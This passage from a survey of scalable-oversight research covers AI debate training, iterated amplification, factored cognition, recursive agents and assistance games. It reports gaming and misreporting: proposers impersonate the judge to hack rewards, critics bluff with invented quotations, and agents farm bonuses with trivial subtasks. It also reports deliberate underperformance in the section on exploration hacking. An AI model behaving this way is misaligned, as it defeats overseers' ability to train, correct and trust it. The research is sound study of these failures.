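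The team blamed two features of the game. The critic earned a reward only when the judge rejected the solution, so it lost if it honestly confirmed a correct one. It also spoke last, so the proposer could not answer its final criticism. The team suggested, but had not tested, penalising the critic heavily if the proposer can show that a criticism is spurious, or having both sides make their closing statements at the same time.

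These results come from one random seed, and the team put more work into the prompts for debate than into the prompts for the baseline without a critic. They are therefore weak evidence that debate works better than the baseline. The critic's behaviour is better supported, because it also appeared, though more slowly, when a copy of Qwen3-30B was the judge.

### A larger test at Google DeepMind

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a stronger model on harder problems in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, the paper behind Brown-Cohen and Kenton's post. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model supplies the reward. Their policy was a model in the class of Gemini 2.5 Flash, and their judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which they froze during training. The problems resembled those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination,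 a competition for strong school students. The judge could solve about 66% of them. The policy started slightly below that and soon overtook it, so a weaker model supervised a stronger one for most of the training.

The proposer reasons privately and then writes a solution. In the debate version, the critic reads the solution, reasons privately, and writes a critique. The judge then votes eight times on whether the final answer is correct. The proposer receives the fraction r of votes in its favor and the critic receives 1 − r, so six favorable votes give the proposer 0.75 and the critic 0.25. One network plays both roles, and each role gets about half of every training batch. The comparison condition removes the critic.

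Kenton and colleagues used the true answers only for measurement, except in one further run where correctness itself was the reward. They defined reward hacking as a fall in the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) between the judge's verdicts and the truth. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. If TP and FP are the numbers of correct and wrong solutions that the judge accepts, and FN and TN the numbers of correct and wrong solutions that it rejects, then

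MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)).

For the invented judge who accepts 60 of 70 correct solutions and 10 of 30 wrong ones, the MCC is 0.52. Suppose a proposer without a critic learns to sound convincing, and the judge now accepts 68 correct solutions and 25 wrong ones. The average reward rises from 0.70 to 0.93, although no solution has improved. The judge's accuracy falls only from 80% to 73%, which looks harmless, but the MCC falls to 0.25. The MCC is also 0.25 for the judge whom the harsh critic has led to reject most correct solutions, so it can reveal exploitation by either the proposer or the critic.

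When Kenton and colleagues trained without a critic, the judge's MCC declined steadily. Rewards kept rising, but solution accuracy peaked early and then fell. The proposer had learned to insert remarks that impersonated the judge or the critic. About 90% of its solutions contained such remarks by the time training was 30% complete, and almost all did by 60%. The judge's written evaluations became less careful and shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. With a critic, the MCC held up for much longer, and accuracy rose to a higher level and stayed there.

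| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge after hearing a critic | 74.7% |
| True answers | 77.3% |

Training on the true answers beats the judge alone by 4.7 points, and debate beats it by 2.1. Debate therefore recovers about 45% of the gap (2.1/4.7), which is the paper's headline figure.

The 45% is uncertain because Kenton and colleagues did only one run with the true answers, compared with three with the judge alone and four with debate. If that run had peaked one point higher, it would have lowered debate's share to about 37%, and one point lower would have raised it to about 57%. They calculate a 99.9% probability that debate has the higher peak, but warn that this is overconfident because it treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

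How long the accuracy lasts matters more than the two-point difference in peak accuracy, because anyone who trains a model on tasks without known answers cannot see where accuracy peaks and so cannot stop there. In that respect, comparing the peaks favors the judge-alone setup. Debate's accuracy may last longer partly because the model learns more slowly, since Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep the two-player game stable. A lower rate would delay both exploitation of the judge and progress in mathematics, though it doesn't obviously explain a higher peak.

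The researchers also tried remedies other than a critic. Asking the judge to choose the better of two solutions led to faster exploitation, because the judge's preferences depended on things other than correctness. Making the proposer write short numbered steps, which should be easier to check, lowered the peak and made the later decline steeper.

### Word limits and a critic that bluffs

Debate worked only after Kenton and colleagues limited the length of critiques. In preliminary runs without a limit, critiques kept getting longer and the critic won almost every debate, because the judge was biased towards long texts. Brown-Cohen and Kenton report that accuracy collapsed. The team then capped critiques at 50, 100 or 150 words, with a penalty that grew with the excess, but did not cap the critic's private reasoning. At 150 words, the critiques became more aggressive, with bold type and emphatic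 language, and the critic sometimes dominated the game, but the solutions remained as accurate.

Kenton and colleagues conclude that debate training will probably lead players to exploit the judge unless something restrains them. A word limit is a crude restraint, and it also stops a critic from properly explaining subtle errors, which are the ones a weak judge most needs help with.

The results on honesty are discouraging. In most runs, the critic's prompt was to be an "Honest Broker", confirm correct solutions, and raise only flaws that changed the outcome. The critic often conceded early in training, but by the end it rarely did, and it behaved just like a critic prompted to make the strongest case against the solution. Some of its criticisms identified steps that the proposer had skipped, while others were quibbles about the wording of the problem, such as whether "number" meant a real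 or a complex one.

The same thing happened when Kenton and colleagues told some proposers to give wrong answers. At first these models complied, and one revealed in its solution that it was supposed to be wrong. They soon ignored the instruction, because solving the problem was an easier way to win, and they reached about the same peak accuracy as the other proposers. The reward overrode prompts for both good and bad behaviour, so a trained critic's fairness depends on how much reward it gets for being fair, which in this case was none.

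In another set of runs, Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by switching off its reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than fifty words. The critic became more dishonest, routinely making up quotations from the solution or falsely accusing the proposer of misreading the question, and it easily swayed the judge. When the proposer could give a rebuttal, the judge went back to discussing the mathematics and its MCC stayed higher, although the rebuttals were full of capital letters and accusations against the critic. The solutions became nearly as accurate as those trained with the normal judge and no rebuttal. A rebuttal had not helped with the normal judge, and Elasky and colleagues had also found rebuttals useless, so extra turns may matter mainly when the judge cannot check the work alone.

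A further experiment by Kenton and colleagues suggests that the judge was part of the problem. They froze the proposer and rewarded the critic according to the true answers. The critic learned to say whether a solution was right reasonably well, but it improved only slowly when it had to convince the judge of the right verdict. The judge was too hard to persuade, or too inconsistent, for arguing for the right verdict to be rewarded reliably.

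The judge's task was also harder than debate theory requires. In theory, one flaw should settle the debate, but here the judge had to rule on the final answer, and a solution with a flawed step can still end in the right number. A judge who accepted a valid criticism might therefore still have to work out the answer alone.

### Why the two experiments seem to disagree

The Qwen team emphasised that exploitation of the judge got worse, while Kenton and colleagues emphasised that it decreased. Their set-ups differed in several ways.

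| | Qwen experiment | Gemini experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Main judge | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite |
| Room for the model to improve | Little | Plenty |
| Length of critiques | Up to 768 tokens, several hundred words | At most 150 words |
| Last speaker | Critic | Critic, except in runs with a rebuttal |
| Solutions trained without a critic | Kept improving | Improved, then got worse |
| Judge in debate training | Rejected more and more correct solutions | Stayed reliable for much longer |

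Kenton and colleagues point to the second row. Qwen3-30B could already solve most of its problems, and they think this is why the Qwen team shortened its reasoning to make the task harder. Their own model still had much to learn about both solving problems and criticising solutions. This difference may matter especially for the critic, because when most solutions are right, it has few real errors to find and can win most debates only by inventing some.

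The incentives that the Qwen team blamed cannot be the whole explanation, because the critic in the main Gemini experiment also earned a reward only for rejection and spoke last. The main differences on the critic's side were that the Gemini experiment had a short word limit and a more capable judge. When Kenton and colleagues removed the limit or weakened the judge, their critic behaved much like Qwen's.

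The "reduces" in the Gemini paper's title is relative to training without a critic, where the judge became steadily less reliable and solutions got worse. In the Qwen experiment, solutions improved even without a critic, so debate had no collapse to prevent, and the most visible change was that the judge got worse than it had been at the start. Both results fit the explanation that adding a critic shifts the judge's errors from accepting wrong answers, because the proposer fools it, to rejecting right ones, because the critic does. Rejecting right answers does less damage to the solutions, as long as the critic does not win every time.

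### Best-of-N as a cheap substitute for training

Full training runs are expensive, and each one tests only one version of the rules. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, used best-of-N selection as a cheaper way to estimate what training would produce. A model writes many solutions to a problem, and the one the judge rates highest among N of them stands in for a trained model's output. A larger N selects more strongly for what the judge rates highly. To include a critic, the model also writes many critiques of each solution, and the one that lowers the solution's score most stands in for a trained critic's output. A solution then scores well only if none of its critiques lowers its score much.

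This lets the experimenters optimize each side separately. They can select hard among the solutions without selecting among the critiques, or select among both. It is much cheaper than RL on a frontier model but still expensive. Each question requires fifty solutions, fifty critiques of each solution and twenty rebuttals to each critique, which adds up to more than 52,000 pieces of text and costs about $500. The main results therefore cover only 28 questions, drawn from programming, grid puzzles and formal proofs in the Lean language. Claude Sonnet 4.6 played the debaters, and a smaller open-weight model was the judge.

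Without a critic, the programming solutions convinced the judge more often but became less accurate under stronger selection, which is reward hacking without any training. Accuracy on the grid puzzles instead rose by about 20 points. Adding a critic eliminated the loss of accuracy on the programming problems and helped with the proofs. Adding a rebuttal further improved accuracy on the programs and puzzles but lowered it on the proofs.

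Selecting the most damaging critiques, by contrast, made almost no difference. A single critique from a model prompted to attack the solution worked about as well as the best of ten. If this held for real training, developers could skip self-play and train a proposer against a fixed critic, which would be simpler and would avoid teaching the critic to bluff.

Kenton and colleagues found the opposite. In their preliminary runs, proposers trained against a fixed critic did no better than those with no critic, and they consider it essential to train the two together. Best-of-N may not show this because it treats each question separately. RL can make a trick that works on every question, such as impersonating the judge, more common in a model's answers, while best-of-N can only select from what the untrained model already writes. A long training run also gives a proposer time to discover what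 a fixed critic overlooks. The Gemini runs on a fifth of the data offer some support for this. Kenton and colleagues conclude from them that learning to convince a judge carries over to new questions more easily than learning mathematics does. Arcadia Alignment regards the question as open because its estimates become noisier as the selection of critiques becomes more stringent, which could hide a small benefit.

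One of its examples shows that a critique can win a debate even when it is wrong. A program was supposed to calculate how many random steps a walker needs, on average, to visit every point of a tree. For a tree made up of a centre and two neighbours, it gave 6. A weak critique also arrived at 6 and failed to persuade the judge. A strong critique claimed the correct answer was 4, and the judge rejected the program. The correct answer is 5, because the walker takes one step to reach the first neighbour and, on average, four more to reach the other. The judge was right to reject the program, but the counterexample that won the debate was also wrong. Training on this verdict would improve the proposer but reward the critic for an error.

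### Exploration hacking

All these experiments assume that the debaters are trying to win. RL can reinforce only what a model does during training. A kind of argument that a model makes in one debate out of ten will appear in more than half of all groups of eight attempts, and training can reinforce it if it wins. One that the model makes once in 10,000 debates will appear in only about one group in 1,250. A model could exploit this by deliberately avoiding a behaviour. This is called exploration hacking, and Buhl and colleagues' safety case cannot yet rule it out.

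In a debate, a critic might withhold a decisive objection, for example because it would reveal something the model is hiding from people. The proposer is a copy of the same model, so it might avoid the subject too. The debate would look normal to the judge. Rewards would level off just as they do when neither debater can improve further, so a plateau in the training curve is poor evidence that the debaters are doing their best.

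Current models can do something like this. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) trained models to underperform selectively. These models then resisted RL meant to bring out their abilities, while still performing well on related tasks. They also found that frontier models without such training sometimes reason explicitly about holding back their exploration when they know enough about how they are being trained. The paper concludes that exploration hacking is a possible failure in sufficiently capable models, but does not claim that it has spoiled an ordinary training run.

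Brown, Kirch and colleagues studied the problem in debate, where they expected it to be worse than in ordinary RL because judges are weak, rewards arrive only after a long exchange, and the two debaters can collude. They gave models a tendency to underperform on one topic and measured how quickly training removed it. Recovery was slower with weaker judges in one experiment and with longer debates in another. The second result is awkward because the theory relies on longer debates to let a weak judge supervise a strong model.

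Accuracy on the affected topic lagged because improvement on other topics no longer carried over to it. Collusion was not the cause, since the debaters agreed with each other less on that topic than elsewhere, and the judge usually penalised their attempts to underperform. The topic made up only about 14% of the training questions, so it received little direct correction. When Brown and colleagues raised its share to half, accuracy recovered equally fast on both kinds of question. A developer could not normally use this remedy, because it requires knowing which topic is affected.

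Buhl and colleagues want "exploration guarantees", which are evidence that a model is not passing up large rewards. They think this is easier than looking for hidden motives because it concerns performance in a game with a known score. One of their ideas is to stop training the proposer but keep training its opponent. If the proposer's reward barely falls, it was probably already playing about as well as it could. But the opponent might also be holding back, in which case the test would show nothing. They expect that a reliable method will need to examine the network's internals as well as its behaviour.

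When Kenton and colleagues told proposers to give wrong answers, training overcame the instruction within about the first fifth of the run. This is only limited reassurance, because the conditions favoured training. The instruction applied to every problem, so every batch worked against it, and the models still produced enough correct solutions for the reward to reinforce. Training would have far fewer chances to correct a model that held back on only a few topics or never tried the better behaviour.

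## Iterated amplification: building hard answers from easy ones

Debate helps a weak judge by giving the AI system an opponent. Iterated amplification gives the person assistants instead.

### The loop

Christiano and colleagues use the example of choosing the better of two designs for a city's transit system. A person asks three subquestions: how useful each design would be, what each would cost, and what could go wrong. Separate copies of the current model answer them, and the person uses the answers to pick a design. A new version of the model then learns to go straight from the original question to the person's final answer, and copies of this version answer the subquestions in the next round. The person and the copies together are the amplified system. Researchers usually call the learning step distillation, because one model learns to do alone what the person and the copies did together.

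In the first round the model answers at random, so it can't help the person, who gets only the easy questions right. The model learns those answers. In the second round the person can give the model the easy questions and use its answers to work out slightly harder ones. After many rounds the model may be able to estimate the cost of a transit design, because in earlier rounds the person answered such questions by combining the model's answers about construction, maintenance and disruption.

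The team that the model imitates grows quickly. Suppose the person always asks five subquestions. After one round, the model imitates one person working alone. After two, it imitates a person with five such assistants, a team of six, and after three, a team of 31. After eleven rounds, the team would have about 12 million members, although the real person never reads more than five answers at a time.

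Training takes far more examples than a person could supply, so Christiano and colleagues add a second model that learns to split questions and combine answers as the person does. This model produces the training data. The person keeps giving it new examples because the assistants improve and their answers change.

The strongest Go and chess programs improve in a similar cycle, in which a search finds better moves than the network would choose alone and the network then learns to choose them. But unlike a game of Go, a comparison of transit designs has no rules that determine the winner. The only standard is how the person combines the answers, for example how much extra cost they accept for fewer delays. The model is supposed to learn this standard from the combined answers, so nobody has to write it down as a reward.

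### What should survive each round

Every model in the sequence is meant to be as trustworthy as the person who started it. *Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, a summary of Christiano's scheme, expresses the hope that the resulting AI will stay aligned with the user's interests while performing as well as the best systems available. The argument resembles mathematical induction: the person is trustworthy, a trustworthy person with trustworthy assistants gives trustworthy answers, and a model that learns only to reproduce those answers is trustworthy too and can assist in the next round.

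To make progress, the scheme also needs a person coordinating several copies of a model to do better than one copy alone. Christiano and colleagues consider this its key assumption. They think it is likely to hold, because human organisations often outperform individuals. The team need not be efficient, since the model can learn from an answer that is only 10% better. The copies can also work one after another, and nobody has to manage rivalries between them.

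Distillation is harder to defend. Anyone can read the team's subquestions and answers while it works, but the finished model doesn't contain the team, and Christiano and colleagues expect it to reach its answers in a different way. They consider this an advantage, because treating a problem as a whole is often more efficient than solving it in pieces. It also means that a readable, well-behaved team is only indirect evidence about the model trained on its answers. The model may have learned something other than the reasons those answers are right.

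In the online discussion of *Solving Math Problems by Relay*, by Goldhaber and Evans, one reader also questioned the starting point, arguing that most people would probably destroy themselves by accident if they gained enormous power, so a faithful imitation of millions of people need not be safe. Another reader thought each unit only has to be honest, meaning that it puts all its effort into the question it is given and passes its messages in plain language.

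### Five tasks with a program in the person's place

The 2018 experiments used five algorithmic tasks. In each, the model received a large set of facts, such as a map of connections between 64 points, and answered questions about them. A short program, instead of a person, split the questions into easier ones.

In one task, a fixed rule moves the occupant of each of 64 numbered seats to another seat, with no two people going to the same one. The task is to find where someone who starts in seat x will be after k moves, with k below 64. For 13 moves, the program queries one copy of the model for the seat six moves from x. If the answer is seat y, it queries a second copy for the seat six moves from y, then looks up the thirteenth move itself. For six moves, the program queries the model twice about three moves. For three moves, it looks up each move without using the model.

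The other tasks split in comparable ways.

| Task | How the program splits a question | Calls to the program during training |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated moves | Ask about half the moves, twice | 7,000 |
| Chains of definitions | Look up how a variable is defined, then ask for the values of its two ingredients | 6,000 |
| Sums over patterns | Fill the first blank in the pattern with 0, then with 1, and add the two sums | 10,000 |
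| Labels in a network | Ask for a point on the way to the label, then ask for that point's label | 20,000 |
| Shortest path | Ask for the first point on the route, then for the distance from there | 24,000 |

Christiano and colleagues compared amplification with ordinary supervised learning, in which the model sees the correct answers. Amplification reached similar accuracy, though it took modestly more training steps at worst and about twice as much computation per question. It needed only the thousands of calls in the table, while supervised learning needed tens of millions of correct answers, because splitting a question is much simpler to learn than answering it. If the same were true of real tasks, training would require relatively little of a person's time.

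Training also remained stable, at least when every question was split correctly. This had been a practical worry because the model learns from a team of copies of itself, so its target moves whenever it changes, and the two could have drifted into nonsense together.

The experiment could not test whether the models stayed trustworthy. The program that replaced the person had no values to pass on and never broke a question down badly. Every question had one right answer, so the program made no implicit judgements about costs and benefits when it combined the answers to subquestions. The designers also made sure that the training questions covered every subquestion the program would ask. With real questions, someone would have to foresee which subquestions a person might ask.

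### When every part has to be right

Suppose an answer is right only if all 100 of its sub-answers are right, and each sub-answer is independently right 99% of the time. The whole answer will be right with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. For the whole answer to be right 99% of the time, each sub-answer would have to be right 99.99% of the time.

Distillation makes this worse because each round of learning can add new errors. In the seat example, suppose the model makes a new mistake 1% of the time whenever it learns a team's answers, and that mistakes never cancel out. The model is then wrong 1% of the time on questions with two or three moves. A question with four to seven moves relies on two of those answers and adds another chance of a mistake. That makes three chances of error, so the model is wrong about 3% of the time. With 32 to 63 moves, there are 31 chances of error, and the model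 is wrong about 27% of the time.

The measured curves show this pattern in a milder form. At each level of difficulty, the model was less accurate than the team it was imitating, and the team was slightly less accurate than the model had been one level below. Further training kept reducing the errors at the lower levels, so accuracy at the higher levels could improve too. This worked because the splits were exact and only the model's imitation of them was imperfect. More training would not remove errors that a person makes in splitting or combining, since the model would learn those as well.

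The scheme's main protection is that a team can be more accurate than its members if the person checks their answers against each other or against the facts. The program for the shortest-path task does this. To find the distance from x to y, it asks the model for the first point on the route and looks up whether that point is connected to x. If it isn't, the program returns a question mark instead of a number. To find the first point, the program collects two candidates, discards any not connected to x, and keeps the closer one. A model that often suggests bad first steps can therefore contribute to a better answer than it would have given alone.

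Voting also protects against errors. If three assistants answer each subquestion, each is right 99% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right about 99.97% of the time, and all 100 sub-answers are right about 97% of the time. This takes three times as much work in each round. But copies of one model do not make independent mistakes. A misunderstanding that the model has learned will probably appear in all three answers, and the majority will then be wrong. Wording the subquestion differently for each assistant should help more than asking it the same way three times.

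### People who see only one piece

Ought, a non-profit research organisation, used people in place of the model to test the assumption that hard problems can be split into easier ones. It calls this idea factored cognition, in which people solve a complex problem by dividing it into small pieces that others can handle without knowing the whole problem.

This is easy in a formal language. Ought (2018) described a prototype that evaluated expressions in the lambda calculus, a minimal notation for computation. After people showed it how to handle two small examples, it could evaluate every later expression by itself.

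Programming was harder. In the autumn of 2018, 103 programmers worked in relay on mathematical problems that would have taken one of them 20 to 90 minutes alone. Each spent ten minutes on a problem, then passed the notes and code to someone who had not seen it before. They started 40 problems and solved four. One programmer recalled opening a ten-page document that took the whole ten minutes to read. The longest chain had 41 programmers, and a mistake in one line of code remained until the last of them because nobody had time to understand the program well enough to find it.

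Goldhaber and Evans do not conclude that the method fails. The players were new to it, and they spread 48 hours of work over 40 problems. That is an average of 72 minutes per problem, which may not be enough even for one person working alone. A relay is also a poor test of amplification, because the players worked one after another on the whole problem instead of answering separate subquestions. They made the most progress when somebody had left a self-contained next step, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers.

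Ought also tried proper trees of subquestions, and found that interesting tasks needed extremely large ones. In 2019 it therefore switched from splitting the task to splitting the job of judging answers to it. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) describes a game in which a judge who may read only 650 characters has to decide what a music review says about an album. Two experts who have read the whole review offer different answers, and one of them is trying to deceive the judge. The judge can ask up to six questions. For each one, the experts again give competing answers, and a new judge chooses between them in the same way.

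These trees also grew too large. One ran for more than two months, with 22 people completing 195 pieces of work on 42 subquestions, and still produced no answer. Ought had expected players to discover good ways of splitting questions as they tried to win, but they mostly found tricks suited to music reviews. In response, Ought had the two experts agree on a single branch to explore, which makes the game much more like debate, and planned to design strategies itself. It said it had not yet shown that the method was reliable.

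In the last, simpler experiment, Ought (2020) had an expert read a film review and make a claim about it that was clearly true or clearly false. The expert backed the claim with subclaims and each subclaim with short quotations. A second expert added quotations as rebuttals. Each judge saw only one step, such as whether a few quotations supported one subclaim. The claim counted as true only if every step passed.

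Judges who saw the claim alone classified 55% of the 49 claims correctly. Accuracy rose to 65% with quotations and 69% with subclaims as well. But Ought chose the cut-offs for passing a step after seeing the results, and separately for each condition. Three other settings gave 67%, 59% and 55%. Even at the best setting, judges accepted only 10 of the 24 true claims, along with one of the 25 false ones. Errors compounding across steps may explain much of the failure to accept true claims. The arguments had 4.2 steps on average, so if sound steps passed independently 81% of the time, only about 42% of sound arguments would pass at every step.

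The errors show where splitting went wrong. One false claim, that a film featured a group of high-school activists, was supported by quotations containing the phrases "rich kids" and "slumming brats". The reviewer meant immature adults, which was clear from the rest of the review but not from any short quotation. Judges also tended to overlook missing evidence. Experts could not point this out in a rebuttal, because rebuttals had to consist of quotations and nobody can quote what a text doesn't contain. Some of these faults came from Ought's rules, and larger trees or rebuttals in the expert's own words might have fixed them. Ought planned such follow-ups, but Wei Dai, commenting later on *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments* (Evans, 2020), could find no more recent results and thought the published ones inconclusive.

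### Summarising a novel in pieces

In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI (2021) chose a task with an obvious way to split it. Their labellers needed more than 12 hours to read a book, so judging a summary of a whole novel is slow, while judging a summary of a few paragraphs takes minutes.

A fixed program cut each book into about 200 passages, and a version of GPT-3 summarised each one. The program then joined these summaries in groups of 10 to 13, and the model summarised each group. This continued, usually through three levels of combining, until one summary covered the whole book. For context, the model was also given earlier summaries from the same level. The researchers trained the model first to imitate summaries written by people, then with RL from human feedback.

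For the main test, two people read each of 40 popular books from 2020, which were too recent to be in the model's training data, and rated summaries of it from 1 to 7. Just over 5% of the best model's summaries received a 6 and just over 15% received a 5, scores that human-written summaries sometimes received too. On average, though, the model's summaries were much worse than the human ones. They included many of the important events but often just listed them, without the connections a person would have supplied.

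Some mistakes came directly from splitting the book into passages. Given only a passage from *Pride and Prejudice* in which somebody asks for the heroine's hand, the model reported a marriage proposal. The rest of the chapter makes clear that this is an invitation to dance. When the model combines summaries at the next level, it can repeat such an error but has no way to detect it. Whole-book summaries received lower ratings than the summaries at any single step, as one would expect if errors accumulate.

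Training did not reward the model for correcting errors in lower-level summaries. People judged each summary only against the text the model had been given, which at the higher levels was other summaries, so an accurate summary of a false one scored well. Wu and colleagues would have preferred to let people and the model go back to the book, but the model could read only about 1,500 words at a time, and the change would have complicated the labelling.

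A model trained only on the first 10 to 13 passages of each book and the summary combining them did about as well as one trained on the whole tree. This is encouraging for amplification, because people supervised a small, easy part of the task and the skill carried over to parts they had not judged. But training at the top of the tree, where a summary has to become coherent, added nothing measurable. The last version of the large full-tree model was noticeably worse than the one before it. Wu and colleagues suspect this is partly because the model trained on summaries from its predecessors and then had to work with its own, which were different.

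This was the first demonstration of the idea on a large task involving language, but it omitted two parts of the original scheme. A program split the books, and nobody trained a single model to go directly from a book to its summary. Keeping the tree makes the final summary easier to trust, because a reader can trace a doubtful statement down through the lower summaries to the original passage. But it means the experiment did not test whether a team's qualities survive distillation.

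### Splitting up the judging

People can also break the evaluation of an answer into steps by criticising the answer, then criticising the criticism. In *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025), Wen, Lou and colleagues propose that each step is easier than the one before. For example, checking an objection to line 12 of a long proof may be easier than checking the whole proof.

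The first test used 32 people and no AI. On 64 high-school mathematics questions, people who worked alone were right 66% of the time. People who critiqued two such answers by comparing them were right 83% of the time, those who compared two of these critiques 91%, and those one level higher 94%. Much of this improvement came from the extra work at the higher levels. A majority vote among seven independent answers takes about as much work as the highest level and was right 86% of the time, so the recursive structure accounts for about 8 of the 28 percentage points gained.

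The pattern was weaker when people judged an AI system that was better at the task than they were. On harder mathematics questions, people alone got 44% right. They got 69% with answers from Qwen2.5-72B to compare, 70% with the model's critiques of those answers, and 66% with critiques of the critiques. The final drop was three questions out of 64, too few to show a real decline, but a smaller model produced similar dips on mathematics and on an English test. Wen and colleagues also found that AI systems had notable difficulty with the higher levels of critique when they did all the judging. One critique helps people considerably, but the only evidence that a long series would help more comes from people judging people.

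Help with subtasks can also make a person's judgment less independent. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) tested an arrangement in which Gemini split a question into subtasks, completed those it was confident about, and left the rest to a person. Over nearly 4,000 questions on topics such as factual accuracy, deception and unsafe plans, majority votes among the human raters were right 64.5% of the time with this help and 62.5% without it. But on the questions that Gemini got wrong on its own, their accuracy fell from 36.2% without the help to 21.8% with it.

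A human overseer is most useful on those questions. In one of the eight sets of questions, Gemini filled in 96% of the subtasks, so people were mostly reviewing its answers. The comparison was not a randomised trial, and Shi and colleagues do not claim that the help caused the difference. The difference is still a concern for amplification, because people combine a model's answers in every round. If they accept a mistake they would have avoided on their own, the next model learns it.

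### Agents that learn to delegate

By 2026, commercial programming assistants routinely delegated parts of a job to copies of themselves. Researchers had begun training models to delegate well, but they rewarded the models for completing the task, and amplification was supposed to make that reward unnecessary.

Gandhi, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Agent Optimization*, trained a single policy that can start copies of itself, give each one a subtask, and use what they return. The copies can start further copies. Every agent in the resulting tree receives a reward for completing its own task, and some also receive a bonus for delegating well:

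reward = own success + λ × (share of its subtasks that succeeded),

where λ sets the size of the bonus. Success comes from an automatic check where one exists, and otherwise from another language model acting as judge.

Delegation helped most on difficult tasks. In a simulated crafting game, where making one item requires first making several others, the agents trained only on problems of medium difficulty. On hard problems, the recursive agent succeeded 88% of the time, compared with 20% for an agent working alone, even though the lone agent had enough memory for the whole problem. This is strong evidence that copies of a model can achieve together what one copy cannot, at least when training can reward them for it.

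The bonus also led to a clear case of reward hacking. In one version, Gandhi and colleagues rewarded the number of successful subtasks instead of the share. With λ at 0.4, an agent that gives out ten trivial subtasks earns a bonus of 4, while completing its actual task earns 1. The agents launched more and more copies to do easy, unnecessary work, and after about 40 training steps their success at the real task collapsed. Rewarding the share limits the bonus to 0.4 and kept training stable. However, one trivial subtask still earns the full bonus, so this version does not specifically reward useful splitting.

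Most subtasks that an agent invents have no automatic check. In SERA, the method from *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents* (Lyu, Li and colleagues, 2026), the agent therefore writes its own. Before delegating a subtask to a copy of itself, it lists criteria for success and gives them weights that add up to 1. The list can't change after that. When the copy finishes, the same model scores its work against the list, and the score becomes the copy's reward.

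Having one network both write the criteria and try to meet them is risky. For the subtask of making six planks, a useful list might give a weight of 0.8 to having six planks at the end and 0.2 to not wasting wood. If training rewarded the network for writing lists that lead to high scores, it could learn to write "the agent attempted the task" with a weight of 1. Every copy would then score full marks, whether or not it made a plank. Lyu and colleagues warn that writing and solving would adapt to each other in this way, raising scores without improving the work. They give this as a reason for their design, but their main comparisons do not include a model trained with that reward.

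Lyu and colleagues address this with evidence from outside the network. They run the same subtask several times, use a program or a separate judge to determine which attempts succeeded, and reward the network for criteria that rank the successes above the failures. In a game that requires agents to coordinate, the earlier method of Gandhi and colleagues succeeded on 51.9% of tasks. Replacing its rewards with scores from untrained criteria gave 51.1%, and training the criteria raised this to 60.3%. When Lyu and colleagues also rewarded criteria for spreading scores widely, performance in the crafting game fell by 9 points, because a wide spread can separate two failures as easily as a success from a failure. These results come from one small model and two artificial games, and Lyu and colleagues acknowledge that agents might still find ways to game their own scores.

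Iterated amplification was designed for tasks where no such outside check exists. The person is supposed to fill that role by deciding in every round what counts as a good way to combine the answers. The predictor that takes over most of this work is trained to match the person's recorded decisions and isn't rewarded for high scores. In principle, this avoids the problem that Lyu and colleagues describe. Results from the recursive agents can't confirm that, because their training always relies on a verified result at some point.

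### Which tasks come apart

When a model both splits a task and combines the results, checking every part may not be enough. In *Superalignment with Dynamic Human Values*, Mai, Kaczér and colleagues (2025) give the example of an AI agent booking a restaurant for a group. Asking people what they like, finding a place that suits everyone and reserving a table are all harmless subtasks. But an agent that reserves a table at every restaurant anyone mentions, and only then looks for one that suits everyone, has combined good parts into a bad whole. Mai and colleagues propose that models split the tasks, because people cannot keep up with complex ones, and that people or human-level AI judge the parts. This assumes that good parts will yield a good whole, which they call "part-to-complete generalisation". They expect the assumption to hold to some extent but have not tested it.

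Tasks also differ in whether agents can work on their parts separately. In the crafting game, which suits delegation, agents ran 84% of their subtasks in parallel. In a test of web research, where each search depends on what the last one found, the figure was under 2%. Delegation still raised success on 50 research questions from 24% to 40%, but the recursive agent took 18 times as long on the questions that both kinds of agent could answer. This is compatible with amplification, because Christiano and colleagues never required the copies to work in parallel or efficiently.

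It is less clear what to do when the important information is spread across many parts. Wu and colleagues give the example of a novel in which affection or resentment builds up through small details. Each detail is too minor for a chapter summary, so the book's main theme can be missing from the final summary. In a mystery, nobody can tell which early details matter until the end. A person who chose the questions as they went along could go back and ask about such details, which a fixed program can't do, but only if the answers made them suspect they had missed something.

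Wu and colleagues consider it an open problem which tasks can be usefully split. The success of recursive agents has not settled this question, because most of the subtasks in Gandhi and colleagues' experiments were, as they point out, smaller versions of the original task. Much real work instead divides into different kinds of job, such as finding information, writing and checking.

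## Assistance games: helping a person whose goal is hidden

In iterated amplification, a person's aims reach the model through answers the person helps to produce. In an assistance game, the machine isn't told the aims and has to work them out, mostly by watching what the person does. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) lists three principles behind the design: the robot's only objective is to satisfy human preferences, it is uncertain at first what they are, and human behaviour is the ultimate source of information about them.

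### One reward that only one player knows

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues started from inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program watches someone act and infers what reward that person is pursuing. A robot that watches people in the morning will learn that they want coffee, but if it adopts their reward as its own, it will try to get coffee for itself. Its objective should be to obtain reward for the person. Inverse reinforcement learning also assumes that the person is doing the task efficiently, but the robot would learn more if the person explained the steps, showed it where the spare coffee is, and let it try, even if the first cups were undrinkable.

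In the game they defined, a person and a robot act in the same world. A parameter θ describes what the person wants. The person knows θ, while the robot knows only how likely each value is. At each step both choose an action, see what the other did, and receive the same reward. If s is the state of the world, h the person's action and r the robot's, the best pair of policies has the highest expected value of

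R(s₀, h₀, r₀; θ) + γR(s₁, h₁, r₁; θ) + γ²R(s₂, h₂, r₂; θ) + … .

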